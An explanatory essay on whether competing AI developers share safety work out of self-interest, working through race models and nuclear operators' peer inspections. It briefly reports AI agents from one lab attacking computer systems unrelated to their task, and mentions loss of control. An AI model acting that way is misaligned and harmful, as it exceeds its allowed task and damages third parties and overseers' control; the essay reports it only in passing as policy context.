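# Will AI developers cooperate on safety out of self-interest, and what happens when states are involved?

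## The prediction and how to test it

A small number of organisations train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as frontier models. These developers, or labs, include American firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as several Chinese companies. They compete for customers, staff and computing chips. They also do safety work, meaning research, test results, incident reports and methods that make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Someone may misuse a model, for instance to break into computer networks, or a model may cause harm by accident. Among accidents, many researchers worry most about a loss of control, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it.

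Some people expect competing developers to share their safety work voluntarily, because an accident at one lab would hurt all of them. If this self-interest prediction is right, governments can leave much of safety coordination to the companies. If it is wrong, or right only for some developers and some kinds of work, someone else has to give developers a reason to share.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) argues that although companies and nations often compete over AI, developers would find it in their own interest to share certain safety advances widely. These advances give little competitive edge, and no organisation or country benefits when an AI incident occurs. The paper does not claim this of all safety work. The candidates it names include risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some methods of verification.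 It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for aircraft orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. The paper came out of a conference in April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of the large labs and of government safety institutes.

### The argument, step by step

Written out, the prediction rests on an argument with four steps:

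1. An accident with an AI system harms the developer that made it.
2. The accident also harms other developers, through new regulation, lost public trust or direct damage.
3. Safety knowledge is cheap to copy, so a developer that has it can pass it on at little expense.
4. Developers that look after their own interests will therefore share it.

The conclusion does not quite follow. The first three steps establish only that a developer gains something when its rivals become safer, and that copying takes few resources. Step 4 also requires that this gain exceed everything else the developer gives up by sharing. The largest of these losses is often the rivalry loss, which is what a developer loses when its rival succeeds safely. For example, a lab whose method lets a competitor release a reliable product six months sooner reduces the risk of an accident but also loses sales. Much of the disagreement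 is about the unstated premise that the gain exceeds the losses, though there are objections to every step.

Step 1, that an accident harms the developer responsible, is weaker than it looks. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a dangerous product normally costs a company money because buyers stay away, courts award damages and regulators impose penalties, but these pressures may be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is. Many victims will be people who never bought anything from the developer. And damages stop at what a company can pay, so it has little extra financial reason to prevent an accident a thousand times worse than one that would bankrupt it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms also have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed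 or hard to trace to its source.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a large language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Even with paying customers, the provider may invest too little in safety, because it is not paid for all the value its investment creates. The firms that build the products, however, generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, so competition does not always weaken safety in this model.

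Step 2, that the harm spreads to other developers, has some support from the developers themselves. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) cites damage to public trust in the whole industry as a reason for companies to cooperate. Similarly, after a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. But the harm need not spread evenly. If customers can tell careful labs from careless ones, an accident at one lab may send its customers to the others, which then profit from it.

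Step 3, that safety knowledge is easy to copy, is true of most written knowledge, but sharing it carries risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists those that a government might see in joint safety research. The research could speed up harmful capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets about a strategic technology, and create openings for deliberate harm. Companies have commercial versions of most of these concerns. The concerns are strongest for dual-use work, which serves both safety and capability, or both civilian and military purposes. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, and probably makes it sell better too.

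Step 4, that developers will share, faces a collective action problem, in which all would gain from cooperating but each gains by leaving it to the others. Every lab would like the industry to do plenty of safety research, but would rather its competitors paid for it. This is a stronger objection to the idea that labs will do the research than to the idea that they will share it. Once a lab has finished a test for dangerous behaviour, publishing it takes little extra effort, and the lab benefits from safer rivals whether or not they share anything in return. If labs still keep finished work to themselves, free-riding is a poor explanation, and rivalry loss or the fear of leaking secrets is a better one.

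### Early statements

Three texts from 2018 and 2019 show how people close to the field thought about these incentives when the commercial stakes were far smaller, though none makes quite the claim at issue.

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, thought competition could prevent cooperation even among companies that wanted it. Suppose one lab cuts its safety spending to move faster. Its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others cut their spending too. They all end up in roughly the same places as before, but with more dangerous systems. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible reason these companies do not race to the bottom in the same way is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make them pay for more of their failures.

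Their analysis assumed that whoever comes first gains at least a moderate advantage, which they admitted might not be true, and they thought the outcome would depend on trust and on the size of several payoffs. They used "cooperate" to mean that a company keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development while it continues to compete. A lab could do that for years without sharing any results with its rivals. Their pessimism therefore applies more directly to corner-cutting than to sharing, although they proposed joint research as one remedy.

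AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) records a more hopeful view. Shah, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, expected developers to take care, since they would die along with everyone else if AI wiped out humanity. He thought it "somewhat untrue" that competitive pressure would push people to build more powerful systems despite safety failures. He contrasted AI with a nuclear standoff, where each side needs to be able to hurt the other, because an AI catastrophe would also destroy whoever caused it. Shah was a bit more worried about a case in which the United States and China each believed that the first to build human-level AI "wins the universe", but even then he expected the prospect of extinction to restrain them.

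This supports step 1 in its most extreme form. Shah did not say that careful developers would give their safety work to rivals. Each developer may also still take too little care, even though a catastrophe would destroy everyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that race even though a catastrophe at any one of them would wipe out what they all have at stake. Each lab keeps the benefits of arriving sooner, including better odds of winning the market, but counts only part of the hazard that its speed adds.

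In the third text, its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and worried that the last stage of developing it might become a race without time for precautions. It would work out the specifics of its promise case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also expected to publish less of its research in future, for safety and security reasons, while sharing safety research became more important.

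OpenAI's promise to step aside is poor evidence for the self-interest prediction. OpenAI based it on a duty to humanity and said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to reach the goal. It named nobody else to judge which rivals qualified. In a later post, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI still cited the clause as part of its attempt to align its incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026, however, its chief executive published a new set of principles, *Our principles*, without the clause. Altman (2026) expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the commitment to step aside. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the promise still holds.

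### Sharing, standards and pacing

Under the name of cooperation people often run together three things that cost a developer very different amounts.

Sharing safety work is the form of cooperation that requires the least sacrifice from a lab. The lab publishes a method, hands over test results or tells others about an incident. This may help a competitor, but the lab's products and speed of development stay the same. It can do this without other labs joining in, choose what to release, and stop at any time.

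Labs give up more when they agree on common standards, because a standard governs what a lab does next. It may have to run tests it would have skipped, give outsiders access, or hold back a model that is ready to sell. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a lab that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, so how much it loses depends on whether the others comply. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is an agreement of this type. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, that calls for four layers of controls and auditing. The pact contains no penalties and no limit on speed.

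Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Amodei stresses that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. Developers still give up more by pacing than by any other kind of cooperation, because it limits the capabilities they compete on. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together.

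As a rough guide, three racing labs in Gan's model take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into capability research, they take 69 months. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule does, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

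Safety standards are no substitute for this. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, up from 5 percent, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 53.6 percent. The common rule lowers it to 4.1 percent. The 75 percent starting figure is a scenario input and the results are not forecasts, but the comparison shows how an industry could have demanding safety standards and still keep racing.

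Pacing has further drawbacks. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American antitrust law might prevent competitors from agreeing to slow down. The burden may also fall unevenly. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for pacing when his own company was winning the race. If everyone slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead and the others lose time they might have used to catch up.

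Amodei's plan and much public discussion combine common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress in a single step. It is better to judge the evidence for each separately, because a lab may be glad to exchange test results and still refuse to slow down at all. A record of successful sharing is therefore little evidence of whether limits on progress would work.

### State-linked programmes and the five questions

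The argument so far treats a developer as a company that weighs its own gains and losses, but some developers are less free to act on their own interests. A state-linked programme is AI development that a government funds, directs, buys for its armed forces or can compel. Examples include the work of a government laboratory and a private firm's work for a defence ministry. Such ties run through the defence and intelligence agencies in the United States, and partly through military-civil fusion in China, the national policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and procurement.

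Ties of this kind can change the balance at step 4. A company loses sales, and perhaps its whole business, when a rival succeeds safely. A government may see the same success by a rival state as a threat to its security, in which case helping the rival build a more dependable system is itself a loss. But a government, unlike a company, can order a reluctant developer to share.

Five questions make it possible to compare cases as unlike as nuclear plant operators, AI labs and governments:

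1. What did the parties share? A general statement of concern counts for less than a test result, and a promise to share counts for less than either until somebody keeps it.
2. What did it cost the sharer? Developers may release work they would have published anyway. The strength of the motive shows only when sharing gives up something of value, such as a secret, a delay or an embarrassing admission.
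3. Who was left out? If labs share in order to prevent accidents, they should be keenest to reach the least careful developer. A circle that admits only the careful ones, or only those from friendly countries, suggests that something else limits the sharing.
4. Does self-interest alone explain it? A lab may share because the law requires it, because its staff think it right, or because it wants to look responsible. The last of these is self-interested too, but it would work just as well if the shared material made no rival any safer.
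5. What did the state do? It may have ordered the sharing, paid for it, permitted it, discouraged it or forbidden it, and a threat of regulation can have an effect without any law.

The last question applies even to aviation, the standard example of rivals cooperating on safety. OpenAI observed in 2019 that airlines benefit commercially because governments around the world are vigilant about safety and investigate incidents in detail.

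## When self-interest leads to cooperation: the models

Whether a developer gains by being careful, or by helping its rival be careful, depends mostly on how much an accident would harm it and how much it gives up to avoid one. An example with invented numbers shows the tradeoff between the two.

### Testing or cutting corners

Two developers race to release a new kind of AI system. Each either tests its system fully or cuts corners. The winner gets a prize worth 100 unless its system causes an accident, in which case there is no prize and each developer loses an amount D. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one cuts corners, it wins 80 percent of the time. The risk of an accident is 5 percent if the winner tested fully and 25 percent if it cut corners.

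| Own choice | Rival's choice | Accident risk | Own expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Test | 5% | 47.5 − 0.05D |
| Cut corners | Test | 21% | 60 − 0.21D |
| Test | Cut corners | 21% | 19 − 0.21D |
| Cut corners | Cut corners | 25% | 37.5 − 0.25D |

For instance, when both developers test, each wins half the time and keeps the prize in 95 percent of those cases, for an expected gain of 47.5. Each also faces a 5 percent chance of losing D.

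Suppose the rival tests. A developer that cuts corners then adds 12.5 to its expected winnings and 16 percentage points to the risk of an accident. Testing pays if 0.16D is more than 12.5, so D has to exceed about 78. Now suppose the rival cuts corners. Joining in adds 18.5 to expected winnings and only 4 points to the risk, so testing pays only if D exceeds about 462. That leaves three ranges:

- Below 78, cutting corners pays whatever the rival does. Both developers do it, although both would be better off if both tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known collective action problem.
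- Between 78 and 462, each developer does best by doing what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together. Both testing is stable, and so is both cutting corners.
- Above 462, testing pays whatever the rival does.

The upper threshold is more than four times the prize. A company cannot lose more than it has, so one competing for a prize worth as much as its whole business is unlikely to treat D as that large, unless the people who run it also count the harm to themselves and everyone else.

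The upper threshold is so high because a developer with a reckless rival is likely to suffer from the rival's accident anyway, and its own care lowers the risk only from 25 to 21 percent. The size of D therefore matters less than how much a developer's own conduct changes the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that in a winner-takes-all race where a catastrophe would hit every player, the harm appears on both sides of each player's comparison and cancels out, so even a very large D deters nobody. In the example, this would happen only if a developer's choice had no effect on the risk.

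Firms might also stay in a race they would rather not be in. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. Developers in the example have the same incentive when D is 200. Each expects −12.5 if both cut corners, but one that withdrew while its rival kept cutting corners would expect −50.

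### Trust in the middle range

Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on what each developer expects of the other. Askell and colleagues put the condition in general form. If q is the chance that the rival cooperates, a developer should cooperate when

q × (payoff if both cooperate) + (1 − q) × (payoff if it alone cooperates)

is greater than

q × (payoff if it alone defects) + (1 − q) × (payoff if both defect).

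In the example, with D at 200, a developer should test if it puts the chance that its rival will test above 35 percent. With D at 100 it needs to be 81 percent sure. From this condition Askell and colleagues derive five factors that make cooperation more likely:

1. High trust: each developer is more confident that the others will cooperate.
2. Shared upside: mutual cooperation is worth more.
3. Low exposure: a developer loses less if it cooperates and the others do not.
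4. Low advantage: a developer gains less by exploiting the others' cooperation.
5. Shared downside: mutual defection is worse for everyone.

The prediction that self-interest will lead developers to cooperate relies mainly on shared downside, and the other factors can easily undo it. For example, when two front-runners are close together, each has more to gain from exploiting the other's caution. Both know this, so they also trust each other less. A company that visibly trusts its rival less then gives the rival a reason to trust it less in return.

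Askell and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. They assume that companies care only about profit, which they regard as a worst case because other motives mostly favour caution. They also assume that companies either cooperate fully or not at all, and that each company sees clearly what the other is doing. Finally, they analyse a single encounter, which probably makes the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are, since companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and retaliate against cheats.

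Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously and react to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. The results depend on the effective hazard, which measures how much the risk of disaster takes off the value of racing. They fall into ranges much like those in the example:

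- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing.
- If it lies between that figure and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

In one of their illustrations, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace. Yet the race continues because a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets if it races at once.

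With a constant hazard, stronger rivalry makes pacing easier: a larger β lowers the first cutoff. Each firm sees the other's speed at once and can match it, so neither expects to keep a lead, and racing gains them little when each firm cuts into the other's profits. This changes when Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model internally and releasing it, because a firm can then race unseen and build up a lasting lead. In the middle range, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access inside a developer, could in effect shorten the delay. But in their model, safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so the firms have no safety work to share.

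### When a rival's success is itself a loss

So far, a developer that loses the race only misses the prize. Suppose it also suffers a rivalry loss, L, whenever its rival wins without an accident, for example because its existing customers leave. With L at 100, the two thresholds rise from 78 and 462 to about 256 and 1,025. Testing against a rival that tests now has a second drawback, because it raises the rival's chance of a safe win from 19 to 47.5 percent. With D at 200, two developers that could both have tested if they trusted each other now cut corners whether or not they do. Each expects −50, whereas mutual testing would have given each −10.

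Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, call a similar quantity enmity. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity, and a disaster at 0. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses s = μ/(en), or s = 1 if μ/(en) exceeds 1.

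When μ is 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 face a 50 percent chance of disaster, and five such teams face an 80 percent chance. If the enmity between the two teams falls to one half, the risk disappears.

In the example, enmity equals (100 + L)/(100 + D). When D is 200, enmity is one third without a rivalry loss and two thirds with L at 100. It reaches 1 when L equals D. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's triumph. This matters for governments because it excludes the most hostile cases.

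Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams at full enmity and μ at 1, the risk rises from one half to two thirds once each team knows its own capability. Visibility helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because developers can respond to what others do. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and cannot respond, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic for developers that watch each other for years, at least where they can see what their rivals are doing. Armstrong and colleagues' teams also cannot share safety methods with each other.

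Gan estimates how much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize and how much from each lab's ignoring part of the risk it creates. Removing the contest first eliminates over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule if the probability at full speed is 75 percent, and 69 percent of the gap if that probability is 25 percent. The shares depend on which cause is removed first, and averaging over both orders lowers them to 65 and 44 percent. Rivalry still accounts for much of the added risk in Gan's model, so better information about shared danger would not be enough to stop the race.

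Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply this kind of reasoning to two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause. In their model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. As in the example, pausing is each state's best choice if the harm from a catastrophe would be great enough, and both race if it would be small. In between, they need to trust each other to pause. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less harm it takes to make pausing the best choice. When one state is well ahead, a fourth outcome is possible, in which the leader pauses out of fear of catastrophe and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The largest advantage in the model is winner-takes-all, so the model doesn't cover a state that would consider itself worse off than before if its rival won. It also doesn't distinguish between a government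 and the companies that build its AI.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that how bad it is to lose doesn't affect which game two sides are playing. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a stag hunt once the chance of doom exceeds 10 percent. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. How bad it is to lose doesn't affect these thresholds because cooperation here means that nobody builds the system, so if both sides cooperate, neither loses to the other. An agreement to test carefully doesn't remove that risk, because both developers are still racing and one of them will win. Even when the agreement is to stop altogether, how bad it is to lose still matters in the stag hunt, because the more a side would lose by stopping alone, the surer it has to be that the other will stop too.

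### When sharing pays

Testing slows a developer down, while handing over a finished safety method need not. Suppose one developer has a method that would cut its rival's accident risk by d whenever the rival wins, and suppose the rival wins with probability p. With probability p × d, sharing turns an accident into a safe success for the rival. The sharer then avoids D but suffers L. If k is the competitive cost of sharing, for instance because the method also makes the rival's product better, sharing pays when

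(D − L) × p × d > k.

If D is 200, p is one half and d is 4 percentage points, the left side is 4 without a rivalry loss and 2 when L is 100. If L is greater than D, the left side is negative, which means the developer would rather its rival have an accident that harms them both than see the rival succeed.

The condition is easier to meet than the one for testing. With D at 200 and L at 100, each developer cuts corners whatever the other does, but each still gains 2 by giving the other a safety method when doing so doesn't weaken its own competitive position. Companies could therefore share much of their safety work while racing recklessly, and we could infer little from their sharing about how carefully they were building their own systems.

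But the gain from sharing is small, so a small competitive disadvantage can cancel it. Suppose both developers test, perhaps because a rule obliges them to, and the shared method lowers the rival's risk from 5 percent to 1 percent but also helps it win. Without a rivalry loss, sharing is worthwhile as long as the rival's chance of winning rises by less than about 4.6 percentage points. With L at 100, the limit is about 1.1 points. Sharing work that affects only safety easily stays within these limits, but sharing a training method that also makes a model more useful may well exceed them.

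Sharing can also backfire. If a method lowers the accident risk only for a developer that cuts corners, from 25 to 21 percent, the recipient has more reason to cut them. The minimum D at which it would test alongside a careful rival rises from 78 to about 123. If D is 100, a recipient that would have tested without the method now cuts corners.

When a developer has several rivals, each rival has its own L. The developer may gain by sharing a method with a friendly rival but lose by sharing it with a hostile one. Publishing the method would give it to both, so a developer in this position will prefer to share it only with friendly rivals.

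Gan models a more radical kind of sharing, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so all labs work from the same frontier. Because no lab can get ahead and each bears all the risk its research adds, they slow down to the pace they would choose together. Gan calls this an ideal. In practice, labs release findings late and keep some research private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals. A leading lab also seems to have little reason to start sharing, since it would give away the advantage it is racing for.

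### Reciprocity and bargains

The sharing condition describes a gift, but developers might also cooperate because they expect something back or fear retaliation. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) tests the effect of reciprocity in an evolutionary model, in which developers copy successful behaviour instead of calculating what to do. A race takes a certain number of rounds. Unsafe developers move faster by a factor s and avoid the cost of precautions, but their risk of disaster grows with the share of rounds they play unsafely. Some developers are always safe, some are never safe, and some reciprocate, playing safe in the first round and then copying the other developer's previous move.

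Reciprocity fails when the prize is near, because a reciprocator that plays safe even once against a developer that is always unsafe loses the race. If unsafe developers are s times as fast as safe ones, a group of safe developers is better off than a group of unsafe ones when the disaster risk exceeds 1 − 1/s, but safe behaviour spreads only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, unsafe behaviour takes over even though everyone would do better if all were safe. In one simulation with a 75 percent risk, 81 percent of developers are always unsafe in the long run.

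When the prize is distant, losing one round matters little, and the small benefits of each round matter more than the final prize. Reciprocators then help keep unsafe behaviour rare, even if outsiders seldom detect it. Han and colleagues infer that announcing that AGI is imminent could itself speed up the race and weaken precautions. If they are right, cooperation based on reciprocity is most likely to fail when AI becomes most powerful.

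However, a disaster in this model harms only the unsafe developer. Han and colleagues therefore show what reciprocity can do alone, without the shared danger that the self-interest prediction depends on.

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) also assume a shared danger and consider a bargain between two states. The leader shares some of its older discoveries, and in return the laggard stops pursuing the most powerful form of AI. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing. While the deal holds, both suffer fewer accidents, because fewer states are trying out untested technology and the laggard receives only what the leader has already tried.

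The leader can persuade the laggard to stay out of the race by sharing technology, even where money would not work. If the leader paid the laggard to stay out, the gap between them would widen until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader would stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

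The bargain often works only when the gap between the two states is the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states accept the deal when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard prefers to race, and at three or more, the leader refuses because it has too little to fear. For some parameter values, the deal holds even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, because the laggard would have to pay for that research and risk an accident that exposed it. Stafford and Trager model the sharing of technology in general, not investment in safety. Their bargain also requires the laggard to accept for good that the other side will win, and a government that feared its rival enough would refuse.

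*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) models states and private labs as the same kind of player. Each decides how much to invest and whether to share what it learns. Shared knowledge benefits everyone, but each player feels less secure as its rivals become more capable. In the model, all of them share and cooperate under three conditions: the benefits of pooled knowledge outweigh the private gain from development plus the insecurity, verification is affordable, and punishment is severe enough to deter cheating.

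These are sensible conditions, but Young's argument for them is weak. The proof is a sketch that relies on a theorem for players who observe one another perfectly, although the model assumes that audits catch cheats only 80 percent of the time. The model uses one quantity for both the insecurity that rivals cause and the severity of punishment, so raising it makes cooperation harder under one condition and easier under another. The payoffs don't include accidents, so players cooperate because what others know is useful to them, rather than because they fear a common disaster. A state in the model is also just another player, so it cannot give orders to a lab.

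### What a state link changes

None of these models represents a government and its own developers as separate players with different interests. But we can still infer five effects of a developer's ties to a state from the quantities in the example. The first four mostly work against sharing.

1. The rivalry loss grows, because national security is at stake as well as sales. With D at 200 and L at 300, giving away the safety method in the example costs the giver 2, even if it has no competitive cost. D may grow as well, because a government answers for harm to its whole population and cannot escape it through bankruptcy, so the result depends on which of the two grows more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable, and that a race would make cooperation on essential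 safety research much harder.

2. Dual-use work leaks into military use. A method that makes a model more dependable may also make a weapon that uses the model more dependable. The sharer cannot be sure that a civilian lab will keep what it receives away from its country's armed forces. This raises k, sometimes for work that an ordinary commercial competitor could have without much harm.

3. The developer may not be free to decide. A lab may conclude that D exceeds L and want to share, while its government, with a larger L, forbids it. Stafford and Trager mention export controls, limits on academic collaboration and even nationalisation as means by which states can keep technology at home. Where a government uses them, its own gains and losses decide the matter, and the lab's count only so far as it can persuade officials.

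4. Secrecy blocks checking. A developer that cannot see inside a classified programme has little basis for the trust that the middle range requires. Secrecy also lengthens the delay that makes pacing fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Even a willing sharer may never learn whether the other side used its method, so it has to guess at d.

5. A state can bind all its firms at once. If the law obliges both developers in the example to test, and the state enforces it, neither has to trust the other. With D at 50, where each would otherwise cut corners, both end up with 45 instead of 25. Firms may even ask for such rules, since common constraints ease the pressure to sacrifice safety in order to keep up, as Bueno de Mesquita points out in UChicago News. But a government can bind only the firms within its reach. If the two developers are in different countries, their governments face the same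 choice as the developers did, each with a D and an L of its own.

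## Nuclear safety: plant operators and rival arsenals

Companies that run nuclear reactors have inspected one another's plants for more than forty years. Governments with nuclear weapons have occasionally helped a rival keep its warheads under control, but have often refused. Comparing the two shows how cooperation on safety changes when the parties are rival states instead of firms.

### The operators' institute

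In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. A presidential commission recommended stricter regulation, but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". In December the utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the non-profit Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They fund it, and their chief executives hold most of the seats on its board.

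The best-known explanation, from Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), is that the utilities had realised the worst-run plant in the country could ruin them all. This is step 2 of the self-interest argument, and here firms acted on it. But they had been just as exposed before the accident, when each utility behaved like an "island unto itself", according to the officials Rees cites.

Congress created some of this exposure. The Price-Anderson Act limits what a plant's owner has to pay after an accident, and since 1975 it has made the owners of all other reactors contribute when the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance. Jack Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of nuclear regulators, calls the arrangement a "suicide pact". An accident at one plant could cost every owner money, even if the public blamed only that plant's owner.

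The utilities also had little to lose by helping each other. Most had a local monopoly in 1979, so a better-run plant in another state took no customers from them. In the sharing condition, both the rivalry loss and the competitive cost were close to zero. Some utilities now compete but still share. They keep power market data out of the exchange, and INPO expects members not to use its information for competitive advantage, according to the part INPO wrote of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), published by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

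### Inspections, grades and premiums

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO worked at the time. Every two years a team of about 20 inspected each site. The team spent two weeks reviewing plant data, two weeks at the plant and another week or two writing the report. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers who joined for that one inspection and could not come from the utility being inspected. INPO then posted lessons useful to other plants on a private website, without naming the site.

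Since then INPO has added continuous monitoring between visits. ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an interview with an INPO executive, describes a digital platform that lets a utility compare its reactors with each other and with the rest of the industry.

Each site gets a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. About 40 percent of sites had a 1, and only these got public congratulations, at the dinner for all conference guests. One chief executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

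The utilities therefore admit to their peers when a plant is badly run, even though the admission hurts them. They also share this with the right people, since every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously, and the weakest plants get the most help. INPO keeps the grades secret, even from people who live near the plants, arguing that plant staff would stop speaking frankly if outsiders could use what they said.

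A poor grade also costs the owner money. Owners insure their plants against damage and lost output through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that charges less for sites with top grades. An owner that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight. By 2011 no owner had tried, and the oil spill commission thought the insurer's board would quickly discuss dropping any owner that did.

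The NRC, which backs up this system, licenses plants, enforces federal safety rules and can order a plant to close. If INPO discovers a violation that the utility has not reported, it makes sure the NRC finds out. In 1991 the GAO, Congress's auditor, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But it found that the NRC had sometimes issued no warning of its own when INPO had already alerted the industry to a problem.

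### Are the plants safer?

By most measures, nuclear plants have become safer. The oil spill commission reported that automatic emergency shutdowns had become much rarer and that collective radiation accident rates had fallen to a sixth of their 1980s level. According to INPO, radiation doses and industrial accidents were near their lowest levels ever at the end of 2024. But emergency shutdowns had just risen after two years of record lows, and INPO was struggling to halve the number of serious events from its 2021 level.

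The plants also run much more of the time than they used to. In 1980 American reactors generated about 56 percent of what they could have produced at full power. The median plant can now generate more than 93 percent, by a slightly different measure that excludes losses beyond the operator's control. Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) quotes INPO's Jeff Place saying recovery from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Much of what INPO teaches therefore pays for itself, whatever happens at other plants.

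It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. The NRC rewrote many of its rules after the accident, and *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, a history of the changes between 1979 and 1985, attributes part of the improvement to federal reform. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

### Would self-interest have been enough?

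The best evidence comes from Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where operators slept on the job. INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems from December 1984 onwards. They returned for more inspections, met with the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and sent it increasingly blunt letters, but its response did not satisfy them. The plant closed only in 1987, when the NRC, prompted by INPO's concerns, ordered it to. An industry panel that INPO convened then condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO had found the problem and helped to remove the people responsible, but more than two years of peer pressure had not shut the plant down.

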